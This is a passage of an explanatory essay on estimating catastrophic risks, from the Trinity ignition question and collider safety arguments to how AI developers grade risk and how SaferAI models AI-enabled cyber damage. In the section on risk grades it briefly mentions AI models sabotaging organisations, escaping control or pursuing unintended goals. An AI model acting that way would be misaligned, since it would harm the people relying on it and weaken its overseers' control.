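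Overlooking a cause can distort the ranking of risks more than the total. If analysts of the imaginary plant with two valves and a generator overlook the common cause, their estimate of the total risk falls by 20 per cent, from 5 to 4.01 accidents in a million years. But the valves' share of the risk falls from 20 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and the generator seems 400 times as important as the valves when it is really four times as important. An owner who used those shares to decide what to improve would ignore the valves.

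## Physics experiments feared to be catastrophic

Accidents eventually tested the risk estimates for reactors and the Space Shuttle. Physicists cannot wait for such a test when an experiment might destroy the Earth, so they have to judge the risk before the first trial. They did this for the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in 1945, and later for two particle colliders: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, which started in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008.

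### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Fusion would release more energy, heat more air and perhaps spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that he did his own calculation at the time and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

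Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the argument compares how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they typically leave a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. These fragments heat the nuclei around them, and some of the heat passes to electrons. Hot electrons give off x-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the x-rays carry it away.

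Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". It fell as the temperature rose, but they found that losses always exceeded gains. A safety factor of 3 would mean that the fire dies out even if fusion releases twice as much energy as expected. Because the safety factor compares two flows of energy, it does not give a probability of ignition.

The report's weak point was that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists estimated this from the size of the nuclei and the electrical repulsion between them. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured it with a purpose-built accelerator and found that fusion was less likely than the three had assumed. The three also acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, which the safety factor did not cover because their calculation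 left it out.

Later work left much less doubt. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a recalculation at the Livermore weapons laboratory that deliberately exaggerated the reaction rates. In that calculation, even with a 375-megaton explosion, the reactions in the air stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Batzel also pointed out that stars have held hot nitrogen for billions of years without any sign of unusually fast burning.

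### Compton's three in a million

Popular accounts often say that the Trinity scientists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* traces the figure to an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in March 1959. According to Buck, three in a million was the limit above which Compton had decided to stop the test, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

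The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, and Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he said, as quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But in 2000 Bethe gave a different explanation, suggesting through an intermediary that Compton himself had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

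Adrian Kent, the Cambridge physicist who had asked Bethe about the figure, infers that Compton did give it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. That is weak evidence, since people leave many newspaper errors uncorrected. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations.

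Bethe had sounded less certain soon after the war. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called public concern about such chain reactions "very well taken". He may only have been speaking cautiously to non-physicists, since he told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time of the test.

No known calculation could have produced three in a million as an estimate, because the energy balance gives no probability. The figure makes more sense as a limit on acceptable risk, because anyone can decide how much risk to accept for the sake of a bomb without knowing nuclear physics. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. But Compton would have needed a probability to compare with such a limit before he could apply it.

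### The argument from nature

Before RHIC opened, some people feared that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them in 1999 and drew attention to a different danger, the strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

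Several unlikely things would have to be true for strangelets to cause a disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a list by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson: strangelets would have to exist, form reasonably stable lumps, carry a negative charge and be small enough for RHIC to make. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), the laboratory's own reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered the danger "firmly excluded" by established physics. They also thought a dangerous event was less likely at RHIC than at older, lower-energy machines.

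To put an upper bound on the risk without relying on theory alone, physicists compared the collider's collisions with those caused by cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. Suppose the Moon has undergone N collisions of the relevant kind, and each has a chance q of producing a strangelet that destroys whatever body it is in. By the same rule as for years without an accident, the Moon's survival puts an upper bound of about 3/N on q. The reviewers expected RHIC to produce n collisions between gold nuclei in ten years, where n is about 200 billion. The chance of a catastrophe is about nq, which is then at most 3n/N. If N is 20 million billion, for example, the upper bound is three in 100,000.

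The argument derives a numerical bound from the comparative judgement that a collision at RHIC is no more dangerous than one on the Moon. Physicists can calculate this bound without estimating how likely strangelets are to exist, because the Moon has a record of past collisions that they can count.

### Where the comparison can fail

A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a nucleus almost at rest, so the products of the collision keep moving very fast and may break up or escape before they do any harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave slow products, which have more chance to react with surrounding matter. The Moon's survival is therefore weaker evidence of collider safety than the number of cosmic-ray collisions suggests. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues derived bounds on the risk ranging from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion, depending on their assumptions.

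A group at CERN considered strangelets that might be produced when two cosmic rays collide in space. These would gradually slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up in newly forming stars. The group assumed that the strangelets would destroy those stars, and used the observed rate of supernovae to limit how often this could happen. Its main upper bound on the probability of catastrophe was one in 50 million over ten years at RHIC. But Ord and colleagues point out that the argument needed about 30 steps.

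A separate problem is that only survivors can observe the Earth's record, as with the record of human survival. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. RHIC had been running for five years when they published the correction. The problem is less serious for evidence from distant stars, since people on Earth could observe a strangelet destroying one.

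Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, extended the argument from nature to the new collider, using the survival of the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars. Black holes were the main worry this time. Most physicists expected any that formed to evaporate immediately, but critics objected that nobody had observed this process. A separate analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore used three arguments:

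| If this is true | Reason to think the Earth is safe |
|---|---|
| Black holes evaporate | They disappear before they can grow |
| They last, but keep their electric charge | Cosmic rays would make charged ones too, and the Earth would stop them, yet it has survived |
| They last and lose their charge | They would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see |

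The dense stars, white dwarfs and neutron stars, matter because they could stop fast, uncharged black holes that would pass straight through the Earth.

### Kent's criticism of the bounds

Kent objected to how physicists used the bounds on the risk of catastrophe at RHIC. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that its result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At the group's bound of one in 50 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, so the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

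Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion. The table uses the Brookhaven reviewers' revised figures and omits the middle of their three bounds.

| Evidence | Upper bound for ten years at RHIC | Expected deaths if the risk equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, fast destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
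| Stars, slow destruction over a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates of how many people RHIC would kill. Kent argued that a bound is reassuring on its own only if one would accept a risk that large. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the bound by the population is the ordinary way to calculate expected loss, though the leader of the CERN group called it "absurd".

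Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim for a risk below one in a million per year for events that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations. This comparison leaves out the benefits of the research, which Kent accepted could justify a higher limit. But he replied that physicists had called the risk negligible rather than worth taking.

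Some people at the two laboratories proposed an "asteroid test", which would accept a collider if it were less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid, whose chance of doing so is about one in a billion per year. Kent rejected this use of a ranking. He wrote that everyone alive will eventually die of natural causes, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. He wanted society to agree on a limit for acceptable risk before physicists calculated whether an experiment met it.

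After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their reassuring remarks and relied on the theoretical arguments. They may well have been right about the physics, but the case for safety then depended on how trustworthy those arguments were, which the bounds could not show.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Ord and colleagues write the probability of the catastrophe as

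P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A physics paper provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total probability also includes the chance that the argument is unsound and a catastrophe occurs. With the figures that Yudkowsky criticised, one in 1,000 for an unsound argument and one in 1,000 for catastrophe in that case, this chance is one in a million, so the total cannot be lower than that, however small the paper's own figure is.

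| Probability in the paper | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

The fourth row is plausible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC when he spoke at a conference.

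There is some evidence for the first one-in-1,000 figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. If each of the 30 steps in the CERN group's argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. Bomb physicists also made a serious mistake of this kind before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

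### Does the second figure have any basis?

The second figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is much harder to support. Ord and colleagues concede that people have "very little idea" what it should be. The total is proportional to this figure, so if the figure has no basis, the total of one in a million has none either. Yudkowsky's complaint that such numbers lend false authority applies mainly to this second figure.

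*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the risks of AI, answers a similar objection by arguing that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. But those engineers could draw on earlier flights with the same kind of booster joint, while nobody had comparable experience of strangelets.

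One could try to estimate the figure from Glashow and Wilson's four conditions. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is one in 10,000. At 1 per cent each, it is one in 100 million. If the safety argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the overall risk would be one in 10 million in the first case and one in 100 billion in the second. These figures may be too low, because a mistake in the safety argument could come from the same misunderstanding of physics that makes the conditions seem unlikely.

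The formula is more useful for finding a threshold. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people the overall risk must be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reply that the chain of unlikely conditions is such an argument. The dispute would then be about whether those conditions are still unlikely if the safety argument is unsound.

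The lack of a basis also counts against extremely small figures. Someone who puts the overall risk below one in 10⁴⁰, but allows a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, must put the probability of disaster below one in 10³⁷ even if the argument is unsound, which is harder to defend than one in 1,000.

Checking can reduce the doubt but not eliminate it. Several independent arguments are much safer than one, but a shared mistake can invalidate them all. Kent warned that the theoretical arguments about RHIC and the bounds from nature were not independent, because the bounds also relied on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommended appointing a second team to look for flaws, and Ord and colleagues later suggested the same.

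### What a safe outcome confirms

Trinity did not ignite the air, and neither collider has destroyed the Earth, but these outcomes are very weak evidence about small risks. Suppose someone before Trinity thought it equally likely that the chance of ignition was 10 per cent or zero. After the safe test, they should still have been 47 per cent confident that it had been 10 per cent. If the two possibilities had been one in a million and zero, the test would have changed their confidence almost not at all. Twenty years of safe running at a collider give an upper bound of about 14 per cent on a constant annual risk, which is too high to be reassuring. For a slow catastrophe like the one the CERN group considered, an intact Earth does not rule out that it has already begun.

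Measuring the feared process is much more informative than observing that no catastrophe occurred. The Oak Ridge experiments showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, which increased the margin of safety for bombs that nobody had yet tested. At RHIC, physicists found that the numbers of particles produced agreed well with simple thermodynamic models. According to Ellis and colleagues, this agreement severely limits how many strangelets the LHC could produce, a limit that could not have been inferred from RHIC's safe operation alone.

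## How AI risks are ranked and estimated now

Physicists judged the danger of each collider before it started. AI companies have to make a similar judgement several times a year, whenever they finish a more capable model. In 2025 and 2026 they mostly tested what a model could do and described the remaining risk in words such as "low". Some researchers tried to estimate the harm in dollars instead.

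### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company that uses a capability threshold takes precautions once a model can do some stated thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists who can develop new kinds. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached CB-1. It treated Opus 5 as though it had reached that threshold, and added protections such as automatic filters and controls against theft of the model.

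A risk threshold limits the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that caps, in percentage points, how much an AI system may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Aviation already has such limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that American regulators require failures that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

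Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, since a capability matters only because of the harm it may cause. A model that writes excellent malicious software adds little risk if its likely targets are well defended. But risk is much harder to measure than capability. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes this to the lack of historical data, the possibility of new kinds of failure and the difficulty of modelling how people and technology interact. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would create that much risk, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

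In a hypothetical case, a regulator will accept a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in the annual chance of a billion-dollar cyber attack. Experts estimate that a model adds 0.1 points if it can solve easy hacking tasks, 0.4 points if it can solve moderate ones and 2 points if it can solve hard ones. On these estimates, the capability threshold belongs at the hard tasks. If all three estimates are ten times too low, their ranking and ratios are still correct, but a model that solves only the easy tasks adds 1 percentage point, twice the limit.

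A company that chooses a capability threshold without estimating risk still accepts whatever risk comes from models just below the threshold, and the public cannot see how large that risk is. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They write that it was unclear at the time which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

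### "Very low", "low" and "Critical"

Anthropic also grades the risk that remains after its precautions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, it graded four dangers.

| Danger | Anthropic's grade, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low |
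| Small groups use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-funded groups use AI to make new kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no probabilities for these grades. Because risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, the grades don't rank the dangers by likelihood either. Anthropic thinks new weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, so they could deserve the highest grade even if they were the least likely of the four dangers.

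Anthropic does give a ratio for sabotage. It prioritizes forms that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. This helps it compare sabotage with other dangers, but Anthropic does not state the starting likelihood.

Anthropic then concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because the risks are low. That conclusion depends on how low the risks are in absolute terms. Someone might call both one in 1,000 and one in a million "very low", but a benefit that outweighs a one-in-a-million risk may not outweigh a one-in-1,000 risk.

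The grades are somewhat more informative when Anthropic compares its own models. Several of the grades concern "alignment risk", the danger from a model that acts on goals its developers did not intend.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Grade for alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Very low |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | Very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
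| Claude Opus 5 | July | Very low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Low |

The comparison for Sonnet 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Opus 5, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, describing the risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". One grade therefore covers several levels of risk, and Anthropic adds comparisons to distinguish them. These show the order of the risks but not how far apart they are. The step from "very low" to "low" might be a tenfold increase or a small one that crossed a boundary. The grades are also easy to confuse. The summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed assessment.

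For known kinds of weapon, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" in February and "low but still not negligible" in July. Readers cannot tell from these phrases alone whether the risk had risen or Anthropic had described the same risk differently. The British risk register avoids this problem by giving each likelihood score a numerical range.

Anthropic based its risk grade for Opus 5 largely on a comparison with Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and tests of it had found no new worrying behaviour. This is reasonable if the grade for Fable 5 was right, but any mistake in that grade carries over to Opus 5. Small increases can also accumulate. Seven successive rises of 40 per cent, each too small to change the grade, would multiply the risk by more than ten.

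Comparing two models can show whether one has reached a threshold if the other's position relative to that threshold is known. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2 partly because Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in that field. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold, a weaker model must be too, but if Mythos 5 were above it, Opus 5 could be on either side.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a different kind of grade. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, a level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and in September it assigned the model to that level. "Cannot rule out" is as consistent with a probability of 5 per cent as with one of 95 per cent. It can still justify precautions whose burden is small compared with the possible harm, since these are worthwhile even at a low probability, but not precautions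 that would be worthwhile only if the model had probably reached the level.

OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "very low" aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's grade describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's describes the risk after accounting for safeguards. A highly capable model with excellent safeguards could receive both grades.

Anthropic's own assessments also cover two quantities: the risk its systems add to that from other developers, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If criminals can choose among five equally useful models, withdrawing one barely reduces the danger, so the risk that model adds is close to zero even if the risk from all five is high. Grades also go out of date as models and their uses change. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July.

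### From a test score to an expected loss

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating the harm directly and applied it to cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying on foreign governments by leading states.

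They first chose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and kept those that were common or realistic and in which AI seemed likely to help. For each scenario, they estimated the annual damage without AI by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The figures came from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and an expert checked each model.

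An attacker has to complete every step of an attack, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. The chance of success is therefore itself a product of the steps' probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 55 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 65 per cent, that rises to almost 12 per cent. Modest errors in the estimates for single steps can compound in the same way.

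The researchers then linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. Experts estimated the value of each factor if criminals had a model that could solve a particular task. At the time, the best models in the study solved 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The researchers also considered a future model that could solve every task on both.

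The following figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times | 17 per cent |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times | 20 per cent |
| Chance of success | 5 per cent | 8 per cent | 1.6 times | 43 per cent |
| Damage from each success | $500,000 | $625,000 | 1.25 times | 20 per cent |
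| Expected damage each year | $50 million | $150 million | 3 times | 100 per cent |

The factors multiply, so the last column uses logarithms. For example, the share for the chance of success is ln 1.6 divided by ln 3. If there are really 1,000 groups without AI and 1,200 with it, both totals are ten times too low, but the threefold increase and the four shares are still correct. A security company could still use the shares to decide which part of an attack to make harder. A regulator who will accept at most $500 million of extra damage could not rely on the estimated totals, because they put the increase at $100 million when it is really $1 billion.

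This advantage disappears for an attack that nobody has yet attempted. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline has no attackers and no attempts, so there is nothing to multiply, and someone has to choose absolute numbers for the world with AI. They add that attacks nobody has imagined would require a different approach.

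In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Each round uses only one expert's ranges because an expert may be optimistic or pessimistic about every factor. Mixing experts within a round would let their errors partly cancel and make the final range too narrow.

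### Nine experts and a language model

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The study covered one scenario, in which organised criminals lock a small company's data and demand a ransom. The scenario had ten factors, with five levels of AI capability for each, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers online and revised them.

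The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the AI tasks became harder. Some answers suggest that the exercise tired the experts. One expert, apparently having overlooked the baseline, estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it. Another gave the same figure for a factor at every level of AI capability.

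For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates in the roles of five imaginary experts. They could compare its estimates with those of human experts only for the ransom scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The total increase in risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the total calculated from the model's.

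Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score defined the best current performance, so the model was partly estimating how much its own abilities would help criminals. A low estimate can mislead even if it isn't deliberate, and with only one scenario to check, nobody knows whether the model would underestimate the others by the same amount.

### Do the comparisons hold up?

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities. Current AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails from amateurs. A model that solved every task on both benchmarks would increase the damage further. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario.

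The two exceptions are a reason to be careful with such comparisons. Expected damage fell when leading states used current AI for espionage, and when criminals used it against large companies. In the language model's explanation, AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But the researchers found a second cause in the way the model gave ranges.

For quantities, they used a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If damage is most likely to be $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $30 million, the average is $6.5 million. Reducing the highest value to $10 million cuts the average to about $3.2 million, even though the most likely value is unchanged. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so some of the apparent fall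 in damage came from leaving out very costly attacks.

This kind of error does not cancel in comparisons between scenarios, because it is largest where the baseline range was most uneven. The language model's low estimates of quantities cause a similar problem. Suppose AI triples the number of attackers in one scenario and doubles the chance of success in another. If the model halves the first figure but gets the second right, the estimated increases become 1.5 and 2 times, and the order of the scenarios reverses. A security agency would want human experts to repeat the estimates for at least the scenarios that are close together before using the ranking to divide a budget.

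The broadest finding, that more capable AI would increase the damage, is better supported because the human experts also expected it in the one scenario they studied. It is also the least surprising, and many people would have accepted it without a model.

Numbers have one clear advantage over words here. Murray and colleagues point out in their paper on the method that a predicted tenfold rise in damage can be compared with what happens, whereas a "significant" rise is difficult to prove wrong. The comparison may still be hard to make, because investigators often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI, and records of damage differ greatly between sources. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to find attacks made without it to use as a baseline.

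### When models agree on the order

Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that estimates that differ by a factor of ten might still support the same choice. They recommend building several models with different assumptions. They count it as "a positive signal" if two models give very different figures for annual damage but both rank intervention A above B and B above C.

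The paper argues for this but does not test it. Three of its authors also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of that approach. The following invented figures show the argument's strength and limits. Each intervention costs $30 million a year, and the table gives the annual damage it would prevent under two models.

| Intervention | First model | Second model |
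|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $350 million |
| B | $25 million | $200 million |
| C | $10 million | $100 million |
| C, if both models included attacks through software suppliers | $50 million | $400 million |

If the budget covers only one intervention and both models are complete, a government would choose A under either model, even though the estimates differ by a factor of about eight or more. But the first model implies that only A is worth its cost, while the second implies that all three are. The government therefore needs more than the shared ranking to decide whether to spend $30 million or $90 million.

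The last row shows how the ranking changes if both models have left out a route that only C would block. Including that route moves C from last place to first in both. The models would then have given the same wrong order because both omitted the same route.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence if they could easily have disagreed. Three interventions have six possible orders, so two models that ranked them at random would agree one time in six. With five interventions, they would agree one time in 120. Models that use the same benchmarks, the same list of attack steps and the same language model for their estimates will agree much more often than that, whether or not they are right. The teams that analysed the ammonia plant had also shared some of their data. Jackson and colleagues recommend using models with different assumptions, but most current models share the simplifying assumption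 that their parameters are independent. In fact, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting this is laborious, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

Jackson and colleagues think rough or directional estimates may be enough to choose between precautions, but that using a risk threshold may require cautious estimates and an upper bound on the risk. Current models are poorly suited to this because they include only some of the ways AI could cause harm, and so tend to underestimate the total. If the estimates for the included scenarios are accurate, a total above the threshold shows that the risk is too high, but the risk may also be too high when the total is below the threshold.

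Researchers can do some checks without waiting for a catastrophe. They can change a risk model's inputs and see whether its most important factors stay in the same order, though this only shows whether the model is stable. They can also gather new evidence by testing single steps, for example by giving some inexperienced hackers access to an AI system and comparing their success with that of others who work without it. These tests cover only one step at a time and only existing AI systems.

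### What regulators ask for

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most advanced models should estimate systemic risks and model how the harm could come about. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts have not agreed on what they are. Two companies could therefore follow different methods in good faith and reach results that a regulator cannot compare.

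The Californian law SB 53 specifies the harm more exactly, as a catastrophe that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To complete a risk threshold, a regulator would also need to say how likely such an event may be before a company has to act.

*Dark Speculation*, a 2025 proposal, would have one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, so that analysts overlook fewer catastrophes. It helps that the underwriters assess stories they did not write, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, as it did to the forecasters who judged a Soviet invasion of Poland. But underwriters usually set prices from records of past losses, which do not exist for these scenarios. Even if they correctly priced 50 scenarios that did not overlap, the sum would be the expected loss from those 50 and would exclude any catastrophe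 the writers had missed.
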